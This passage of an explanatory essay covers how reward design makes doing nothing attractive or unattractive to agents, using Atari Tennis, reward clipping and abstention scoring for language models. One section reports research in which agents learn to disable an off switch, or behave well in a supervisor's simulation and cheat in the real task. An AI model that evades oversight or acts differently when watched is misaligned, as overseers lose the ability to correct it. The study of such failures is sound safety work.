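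Ape-X and Agent57 won almost every point, so the game isn't too hard to learn. So did a version of R2D2 with a "bandit", a mechanism that keeps choosing between different settings during training. The two R2D2 results come from different papers, so the bandit may not be the only reason for the improvement. The gap between them is 24 points, which is how much an agent can miss by settling at 0.

### What happens to the scores

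On the human-normalised scale, which here sets the human score at 100, never serving in Tennis scores 153, so a program could appear superhuman without touching the ball. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses the human world record, 21 in Tennis, as the upper reference. The table compares these scales with one that sets the null policy at 0 and the best possible score at 100.

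| Player | Score | Random = 0, human = 100 | Random = 0, record = 100 | Null = 0, best = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −23.84 | 0 | 0 | −99 |
| Human | −8.27 | 100 | 35 | −34 |
| Never serves | 0 | 153 | 53 | 0 |
| Ape-X | 24 | 307 | 107 | 100 |

The last column gives no credit for refusing to serve, but zero is no longer its lowest possible value. The human has a negative gain, like the weak chess player when silence earned a draw. The human-normalised scale avoids this only because it gives credit for never serving. One of the planning agents in *MiniZero* (2023) scored −7.77, which is 103 on that scale, even though the agent lost to the computer and did worse than an agent that never serves.

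### Pitfall and other cases of passivity

In Pitfall, the player runs through a jungle, collects treasure and loses points for hitting obstacles. Random play scores −229, while MuZero, Dreamer and both versions of R2D2 score 0. Standing in a safe place would probably also score 0, but so could moving carefully without finding treasure, and none of the papers on these agents reports a run of the null policy. A score of 0 in Pitfall is only 3.4 when human-normalised, so passivity there at least looks like poor play.

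Reward clipping, a common training shortcut, makes Pitfall harder than its scoring suggests. To use the same settings for many games, researchers often replace any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that Pitfall's penalties can be as small as −1, while its treasures are worth between 2,000 and 5,000. Suppose a route to a treasure worth 2,000 incurs ten penalties of −1. Its true score is 1,990, but its clipped score is 1 − 10 = −9, so doing nothing looks better.

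The Go-Explore researchers multiplied Pitfall's rewards by 0.001 instead, which makes the same route worth 1.99. They treated this as a special case because clipping makes it easier to share settings between games. A designer who checks whether abstaining is attractive should use both the official score and the rewards that the agent trains on, because the two can rank the null policy differently.

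A heavy penalty for side effects can make doing nothing look better than doing the task clumsily. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that comparing each action with inaction may make agents passive "precisely when safety demands that they act".

Agents trained in tennis simulators can show a milder kind of passivity. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) trained an agent that won at least 98% of its matches against evenly rated opponents, but with defensive shots and long rallies, which he considers unrealistic. His simulator gives a reward of 0.05 for every shot that keeps a rally going, along with rewards for winning or losing the point, a bonus for aggressive winners, and a smaller penalty for aggressive errors.

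Leaving out fatigue, opponent skill, discounting and the other bonuses, we can calculate the average reward per point for an agent that always plays the same shot:

| Shot | Wins the point | Loses the point | Rally continues | Reward per point | Without the 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 89% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 16% | 15% | 69% | 0.45 | 0.34 |

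The small reward for continuing is enough to make the lob the better choice. The lob also wins more points in the end, 55% against 52%, so the agent's caution makes sense if only results matter. Unlike an agent that refuses to serve, this one plays and gets practice.

An agent may do nothing even when abstaining isn't too attractive. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and no reward is negative. Never serving scores 0, so it is the worst policy. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that handles text and images, often did nothing. When its prompt contained the full history of the game, it chose only no-ops in 48.8% of turns in the second half of each run. With a short, organised history, the figure was 0.7%.

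The change in prompt didn't alter the value of any policy, so policy values can't explain the difference. The model also sometimes lost a ball and failed to press the button for the next one. Its average score was 2.3 with text messages about rewards, lost lives and restarts, and 1.5 without them. The test software replaces any answer it can't parse with a no-op, so a researcher who counts no-ops should separate deliberate ones from those caused by formatting errors.

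### A timer on the serve

The two-player version of Atari Tennis penalizes stalling. An ordinary point gives 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. According to the Farama Foundation, a player who doesn't serve within 3 seconds of receiving the ball also gets −1, and the timer starts again.

The timer makes stalling worse than losing every point. With a 5-minute limit, a player who has the first serve and never uses it gets −1 a hundred times, while a player who loses every point gets only −24 before the match ends. But this comparison doesn't prove that V^∅ = V_min, because a player might do even worse by combining the two ways of losing.

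Suppose a player can lose each point in 2 seconds, and the players alternate serving each game. The player could lose the first four games and three points of the fifth, 19 points in all, in 38 seconds. It could then stop serving for the remaining 262 seconds and collect 87 more penalties, for a total of −106, which is worse than the −100 from doing nothing.

If losing a point always takes at least 3 seconds, no policy can receive more than 100 penalties in 5 minutes, so a player who starts with the serve has no worse option than stalling. The timer therefore passes the test from that state only if it is at least as fast as the quickest way to lose a point. It may still fail in the middle of a rally, because a player who stands still might be positioned to return the ball, while one who runs away would lose the point.

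According to the documentation, the late-serve penalty means the game is "no longer a purely zero-sum game". After an ordinary point, the players' rewards add up to 0. After a late serve, the server has lost 1 and the opponent has gained nothing, so they add up to −1. One player's score then no longer determines the other's. If a tournament ranks players by the difference between their scores, a late serve sets the server back by 1 and a lost point by 2, so a player would lose less by stalling for 3 seconds than by serving and losing the point.

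Giving the opponent a reward of 1 for each late serve would solve this. The designer could go further and count a late serve as a lost point in the match. An idle player would then lose each of its service games in 12 seconds. If the opponent also won every point on its own serve, the idle player would finish with −24, the lowest possible score.

A designer could also stop the agent from serving. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) lists modified versions of Tennis in which the player on one side of the court always serves. If the computer always served without waiting for the agent, standing still would lose points. But the agent would never learn to serve, so this changes the task more than a timer does.

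Anyone relying on the timer should first check that it runs. The Farama Foundation's description includes the 3-second rule, but its version history lists "No action timer" for version 2, and the current version is 3. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.atari.tennis.tennis* contains no timer either, though the underlying game software may provide one. Holding NOOP on serve for ten seconds should settle the question, since a working timer would produce three penalties.

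### Testing whether doing nothing is the worst option

The easiest test is to run the null policy and compare its score with that of random play. If random play scores lower, abstaining is not the worst option, because at least one policy does worse. In Tennis, the null policy scores 0 and random play scores −24, so abstaining is clearly not the worst option there. If the outcome depends on chance, the designer needs to run each policy many times. For their SafeLife environment, Wainwright and Eckersley sample 1,000 states to describe what happens without an agent.

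If random play scores higher than doing nothing, that is only weak evidence that doing nothing is the worst option. *The Arcade Learning Environment* reports that in Atari Boxing, random play scored −1.5 and every agent that only repeated one action scored −25 or less, so doing nothing is much worse than random play. But the planning programs won by 100 points, and if a player can also lose by 100, some other policy may be even worse.

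The rules can sometimes give a definite answer. A game of Pong ends when one player has 21 points, so no score can be below −21. The best single-action agent in the same paper scored −21.0, so doing nothing also scored −21.0, and abstaining in Pong already has minimal value from the start.

The next test is to train an agent on the negated reward, so that it tries to lose, and compare its value with V^∅. If the agent does worse than the null policy, abstaining isn't minimal. If it doesn't, the agent may just be too weak to find a worse policy. A weak agent also makes abstaining look closer to the worst option than it is. For example, if V^∅ is −25, V_min is −100 and the trained agent reaches −30, abstaining appears to be only 5 points above the worst policy, when the true gap is 75.

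The minimising agent can get stuck abstaining, just as an ordinary agent can. If it starts with roughly random play in Boxing, standing still lowers its score from −1.5 to −25 or less. It may then keep standing still and never learn to lose by more. The designer would find that the agent's value equals V^∅ and wrongly conclude that no policy is worse than abstaining. Forbidding the null action in some training runs would force the agent to look for other ways to lose.

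A range is also safer to report than a single estimate. If the lowest value found in training is −30, the rules allow nothing below −100, and V^∅ is −25, then abstaining is between 5 and 75 points above the worst policy. The designer should turn off reward clipping for this test, because an agent trained on clipped rewards may collect many small penalties instead of a few large ones.

If the task varies, a single minimising agent may not find the worst case for every version. The worst-case value that Marklund and colleagues considered assumes an agent that knows which version it is in. Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors and a reward of −1 behind the other, with the positions equally likely. An agent that doesn't know the positions averages 0 whatever it chooses, while one that knows them can always get −1. A designer who wants non-negative gains in every version must either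 train a separate minimising agent for each or tell a single agent which version it is in.

The designer needs to repeat both tests from many states, since abstaining can be the worst option at the start but not later. For Atari games, she can use the one-step test from the earlier construction. She saves the game, tries one action, does nothing until the end, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. She then restores the saved game and tries the next action. In Tennis, serving and then doing nothing will usually lose a point, so the test fails as soon as she tries FIRE.

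*The Arcade Learning Environment* can save and restore games and simulate up to 6,000 frames per second, so a 5-minute game can take as little as 3 seconds. At that speed, testing all 18 actions from 1,000 states would take about 15 hours on one machine, or longer if chance affects the outcome and each test needs several runs.

The choice of states matters more than their number. The null policy never reaches a rally in Tennis, so 1,000 states from its own games would all show a player waiting to serve. The designer should also take states from random play, from skilled agents and from agents that try to lose. Even then, the test can miss a rare state in which some action is worse than doing nothing. For example, the can-collecting robot passes with a full battery and fails with a low one, so it would wrongly pass if the sample included no low-battery states.

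For small problems, the designer can calculate both values exactly. She finds V^∅ by solving one linear equation per state. To find V_min, she can start with V^∅ and repeatedly replace the value of each state with the lowest value that any action offers:

V(s) ← min over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) ].

For the can robot, both states start at 10, and the values change as follows:

| Round | High battery | Low battery |
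|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.50 |
| 2 | 10.00 | 7.83 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 7.52 |
| 4 | 9.88 | 7.38 |
| Limit | 8.75 | 6.25 |

The high-battery value doesn't change for three rounds, so a designer who watched only that state and stopped early would conclude that waiting was the worst policy. She has to continue until all the values stop changing noticeably.

Also calculating the optimal values shows whether a passive agent has learned badly or is responding correctly to its rewards. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) gives an example from a teaching exercise where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a pit. When the reward for falling in was raised to 5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs. Reaching the goal was still the better choice, with an exact value of 6.38 compared with about 4 for reaching a pit. But the pit was closer and ended the episode, so the agent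 rarely got far enough to learn about the goal.

Comparing the optimal value V* with V^∅, the value of doing nothing, shows whether an agent that abstains has failed to learn. In Tennis, a policy worth about 24 exists, so an agent that settles at 0 has failed. If V* and V^∅ were equal, doing nothing would be optimal, and more training or exploration couldn't improve on it. Even an exact calculation of these values can be wrong if the model doesn't match the software, for example because it includes a serve timer that the software never runs.

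## When abstaining is punished too hard

Suppose a delivery robot detects a fault in its brakes before it leaves the depot. Its designer has given staying in the depot the lowest possible score, so the robot sets off. Even a crash would score no lower than staying, and the robot might make the delivery without crashing.

When V^∅ = V_min in every state, an agent that maximises its value never has a reason to prefer abstaining, however poor its prospects, and it has no acceptable way to stop. In the robot's case, the problem is in the scores. To make staying in the depot the worst option, the designer had to score it no higher than a crash, and few people would agree with that ranking.

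It is still reasonable to accept it in some tasks. A scale with a floor lets researchers compare gains as ratios and read normalised scores as probabilities. An agent that can't gain by refusing to play also has to practise, and losing points in a tennis simulator harms nobody. The arrangement suits chess especially well because a loss is already the worst result, so making a player lose for not moving doesn't rank inaction below a worse outcome.

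In other tasks, doing nothing is the right response to doubt. A pharmacist who can't read a prescription shouldn't dispense her best guess, and a grid controller with a broken sensor may do better to leave the grid alone. The disagreement is over whether trying can turn out worse than not trying. The rules of chess guarantee that it can't, but there is no such guarantee for drugs or brakes.

### An exam question as a one-step process

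This conflict is easy to study in language models because answering a single question is a one-step MDP. The state is the question. The model either answers or takes the null action, "I don't know", and the episode ends. The probability that the model's answer would be right is q.

Many exams give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever there is any chance of being right. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name a random day and be right about once in 365 times. Over 365 such questions, guessing produces an average of about one point and 364 false statements, while always answering "I don't know" scores 0.

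A model that gives wrong answers on purpose also gets 0, so V_min = V^∅ = 0. Ordinary exam marking therefore makes abstaining the worst option even when the task is unmodified.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that giving no credit for abstaining helps to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods (hallucinate). They prove that if a grader gives only ones and zeros, and always gives zero for abstaining, then abstaining is never a best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with made-up details. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

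They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, but a wrong answer now scores −t/(1 − t). This is the penalty rule that Che and colleagues used, with λ = t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = [q(1 − t) − t(1 − q)]/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

Since t is below 1, the denominator is positive, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when q is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering, which the model should compare with the score of 0 for abstaining.

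| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

With any penalty for wrong answers, abstaining is no longer the worst option, and a model that guesses carelessly has a negative gain over abstaining. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kalai and colleagues restated the rule in 2026 so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Multiplying the old scores by 1 − t and adding t gives the new ones. The best decisions stay the same and no score is negative, though abstaining still scores between a wrong answer and a right one. A designer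 can therefore keep scores non-negative without making abstention the worst option. She needs to make it the worst only if she wants every gain over abstaining to be non-negative.

The rule also relies on the model estimating q fairly well. Suppose a model believes it is 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%. At a threshold of 0.75, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

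### Experiments that reward abstaining in training

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with two different reward schemes. The first gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so refusing was penalized as much as being wrong. The second gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested both versions on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents available. The version trained with the first scheme was right 60.3% of the time and wrong 39.5%, so it almost never refused. The version trained with the second was right 56.6% of the time, less than 4 percentage points lower, and wrong 19.4% of the time, about 20 points lower.

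When training compares only wrong answers and refusals, the harsher rule gives them all −1, so the model learns nothing from them. If refusals get 0 instead, the model learns to refuse from the same attempts.

The trade was less favourable when Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same model on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. In their own method, a refusal gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one of the model's attempts at the question is right, and 1 if none is. Early in training, they mix in questions for which only right answers earn a reward, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

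| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 1 for right, 0 for refusing, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Reward adjusted to the question | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Which row is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. If that ratio is below about 0.5, the model that never refuses does best. The adjusted reward does best between 0.5 and 1.5, and the fixed penalty does best above that. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused 32.5% of these questions before training and none after training without credit for refusals. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%.

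In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy had a different penalty λ for a wrong answer, and refusing always scored 0. With λ = 0, the model almost never refused and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, it refused about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and was wrong on fewer than 2% overall. With λ = 20, it refused every puzzle.

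They also scored each copy under the other copies' penalties. The λ = 0 model averaged 0.84 when mistakes carried no penalty but −2.36 when each carried a penalty of 20. The λ = 10 model averaged 0.56 at that higher penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports similar control in 2026 experiments that instead varied the reward for abstaining, which traded accuracy against false answers.

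Refusals are also useful for deciding which questions to pass to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each puzzle to the most cautious model first, then to a less cautious one whenever a model refused. The chain solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 attempts, compared with 83.7% for the λ = 0 model alone. A model that never refuses gives no signal about which questions to pass on.

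Stating a penalty in the prompt has much less effect than training with one. The same researchers told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each wrong answer. The models typically refused less than 1% of the time, and as the penalty rose, their expected scores soon fell below what they would have earned by refusing every question.

Moon found that small open models refused readily when the prompt listed refusal as an allowed reply. Across 12 versions of four models, adding one line that did this raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A model that refuses often may therefore be just as insensitive to the stakes as one that never refuses.

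### Guessing rates on AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge on which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and a refusal scores zero. By the formula above, a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right, including refusals and partial answers.

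When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. On the current version, v1.1, the lowest guessing rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answers about 12% of questions wrong. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, is then about 57%.

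These rates don't by themselves show why a model guesses. A high rate could come from exam-style training or overconfidence, but even a model that knew its chances exactly could have one. Suppose such a model faces 100 questions and has a 60% chance of getting each right. Answering them all is the best policy under the benchmark's scoring and earns a net score of 20 on average. But because the model never abstains, every response that isn't right is a wrong answer, so its guessing rate is 100%.

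The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model with 90 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 4 refusals has a rate of 60%. Another with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 refusals has a lower rate, 50%, although it makes almost seven times as many mistakes. To show that the scoring caused the guessing, researchers would need to train copies of one model under different scoring rules, as Wei and colleagues did.

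### When a supervisor substitutes the null action

People who train or run an agent sometimes block a dangerous action and make the agent do nothing instead. How much reward the agent loses depends on what the null action is worth.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery. Searching now and acting optimally afterwards is worth 11.29. If a supervisor blocks the search and the robot waits for one step instead, its value is 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 12.17, so the robot loses nothing. But if the supervisor substitutes the "abstain" action from the modified process, the robot enters an absorbing state worth −5, which ends the whole task even though the supervisor only wanted to prevent one search. The block then lowers the robot's value by 16.29, so any way of avoiding the supervisor becomes valuable.

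Whether an agent learns to avoid blocks depends on the learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four:

- Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent can take the best action at every later step. Future blocks never enter the estimate.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent's own choice will go through at the next step, so it ignores blocks too.
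- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent really carries out at the next step. It can learn to stay away from states where blocks are likely.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they can discover any profitable way around the supervisor.

In one test, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable it, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa generally didn't, because they ignored the interruptions. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this change to their actions too.

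In a third test, the supervisor replaced cheating with a heavily penalized "abort" action, worth −3. Before letting the agent proceed with the real task, the supervisor checked how its policy behaved in a simulation. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Q-learning cheated in both, and the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning's behavior arguably preferable, because it makes the fault in the reward obvious.

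The proof that Q-learning ignores blocks requires the agent to carry out every action in every state repeatedly, so it doesn't cover an action that the supervisor always blocks. And if the training program records the result of the null action as the result of the action the agent originally chose, even Q-learning will learn that the choice leads to a block.

### Penalties that training can't use

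Training software can change the penalty a designer chose. With reward clipping, for example, penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer all become 1, so the model will learn a 50% confidence threshold for answering in each case.

Clipping can also stop abstaining from being the worst option. It turns a single reward of −10 for abstaining into −1, which is too small a penalty in a task that continues. Giving a reward of −1 at every step in the absorbing state avoids this, because clipping does not change those rewards.

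Some methods for training language models have the same effect without clipping. They sample a group of answers to one question, subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a group contains only two different rewards, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of two refusals and six wrong answers, each refusal counts as 1.73 and each wrong answer as −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9.

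Che and colleagues prove that when a model has almost stopped answering, this division makes the effective penalty 1, whatever the nominal penalty. With a nominal penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only if it is at least 82% likely to be right. Training instead pushes it to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. So raising the penalty to prevent bad guesses may not make the model more cautious.

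He and colleagues removed the division, but questions with high thresholds then dominated the updates and made training unstable, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a given threshold t by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. This doesn't change when answering is the better choice, because it multiplies the expected score by a positive number. By the end, a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one −t, so every reward is between −1 and 1.

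They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in this way, with the threshold in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's refusal rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When they restored the division, the refusal rate barely changed with the threshold.

A very large penalty, meant to rule out one bad policy, also makes it harder to tell good policies apart because their values become harder to estimate. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.2, and after either one the agent abstains by accident 1% of the time. If the penalty for abstaining is 10, the agent needs about 200 trials of each action to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1, ignoring other sources of randomness. If the penalty is 1,000, it needs about 2 million trials of each.

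### How a low floor flatters every agent

Recall that a normalised score divides a policy's gain by the largest possible gain. Suppose the optimal value is 1 and abstaining is worth 0. Two agents worth 0.2 and 0.4 then score 0.2 and 0.4. If the designer lowers the value of abstaining to −1, their scores become

(0.2 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.6 and (0.4 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.7.

Neither agent has improved. One used to score twice as much as the other, and now its lead looks small. An agent that did more harm than good can even acquire a respectable score:

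| Value of abstaining | Agent worth −0.5 | Agent worth 0.2 | Agent worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| −10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Lowering the value of abstaining by d divides each agent's distance from a perfect score by 1 + d. The agents' ranking within one task therefore stays the same, but their ranking by average score across several tasks can change.

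Suppose Agent A scores 0.2 on one task and 0.6 on another, while Agent B scores 0.5 and 0.4. B leads on average, by 0.45 to 0.40. Lowering the value of abstaining from 0 to −1 in just the first task raises A's score there to 0.6 and B's to 0.75, so A now leads on average, by 0.60 to 0.575. A benchmark designer who sets the penalty for abstaining separately in each task can therefore change the winner without meaning to.

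Publishing the raw values of the null policy and the best known policy lets readers undo the scaling. Reporting a random policy's score also helps. If random play scores 0.9, the null policy's value is probably too low a floor for the scale to be of much use.

### Signs that the penalty is too high

The most direct check is to compare the agent with a policy that always abstains, scoring both by how their choices would actually affect people. If the agent does worse and still never abstains, the penalty for abstaining is probably too high, though the agent may also be overestimating its chances of success. Tasks with no good action, such as delivering a parcel with no address or answering an unanswerable question, help to separate these explanations. If an agent correctly reports a near-zero chance of success and tries anyway, it has the wrong incentives.

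The designer can also train copies with different penalties for bad actions and see whether they abstain at different rates. A high abstention rate under one prompt isn't enough, as Moon's results show. The designer should also check which cases the agent declines, because an agent that abstains at random is no safer on the cases it accepts.

Some agents may satisfy a rule against idleness without doing anything useful. A courier robot might drive around the depot to avoid being counted as idle, and a chess program might play random moves to avoid a forfeit. If activity rises but completed work doesn't, the designer has penalized stillness without encouraging the task. Repeated attempts to enter places where a supervisor can't intervene are a more serious warning sign.

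### Giving the agent another way to stop

A separate waiting action, like the gardener's, lets an agent pause without forfeiting, but it doesn't help an agent that ought to give up. For that case, the designer can add a safe stop, which ends the episode and hands the task to a person or a backup system. If stopping is worth w, the agent should stop whenever its best other option is worth less than w.

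For the robot with faulty brakes, let a delivery be worth 1, a crash −50 and a safe stop 0. Staying in the depot without reporting the fault is also worth −50, so it ties with a crash as the worst outcome. With sound brakes and a crash rate of 1 in 10,000, setting off is worth 0.995. With faulty brakes and a crash rate of 5%, it is worth 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55. The robot therefore sets off if its brakes work and makes the safe stop if they don't. Setting off and stopping safely are worth the same at a crash rate of 1 in 51, or about 2%. Without the safe stop, the robot would set off despite a 5% risk of crashing, because −1.55 is better than −50.

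The supervisor could then replace a dangerous action with the safe stop instead of the forfeit. But on a normalised scale where the forfeit scores 0, a robot that makes a safe stop every morning and never delivers anything scores about 0.98. The designer should report the safe stop's score next to the agent's, because otherwise a robot that delivers nothing will look nearly perfect.

Choosing w is difficult because the agent always stops if it is too high and never stops if it is too low. *Knowing When to Quit* leaves it to the developer as a fixed setting, while *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, sets the basic reward for refusing separately for each question. This reward is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right, with that chance first scaled by a "courage" factor, so the agent gains by answering when the scaled chance is above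 one half. An inaccurate estimate therefore makes the reward for refusing too high or too low.

Designers can also train the agent with realistic penalties and a safe stop, and use the modified MDP only to score the finished policy. If the modification only adds an abstain action, the agent doesn't need retraining, because policies that never take that action keep their values. This separation of training and scoring fails if developers tune their agents to raise the published score. Kalai and colleagues make this complaint about benchmarks, which were meant to measure models but now influence how developers train them.

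A developer can apply the threshold after a language model has answered, as Che and colleagues propose. Moon made small models answer every question, estimated the probability that each answer was right, and kept only the answers above the threshold. This filter kept 46% of the answers at a threshold of 0.5, and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, it scored clearly better than letting the models refuse on their own. But when Moon fitted the estimates on one set of questions and applied them to a harder set, the filter at 0.75 did worse than refusing everything. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with a learned selector that decides which answers to keep. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector kept more answers than a simple confidence filter, with fewer mistakes among them.

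A developer who plans to train an agent first and reward stopping later should make sure that the agent still stops sometimes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined agents that have to decide when to abandon a familiar action that has started to fail. Agents that rarely switched before reinforcement learning didn't learn to switch during it, and ended up switching even less. The same could happen with safe stopping. By the time the developer rewards it, the agent may stop too rarely to earn the reward, and the developer may have to teach stopping again from examples.
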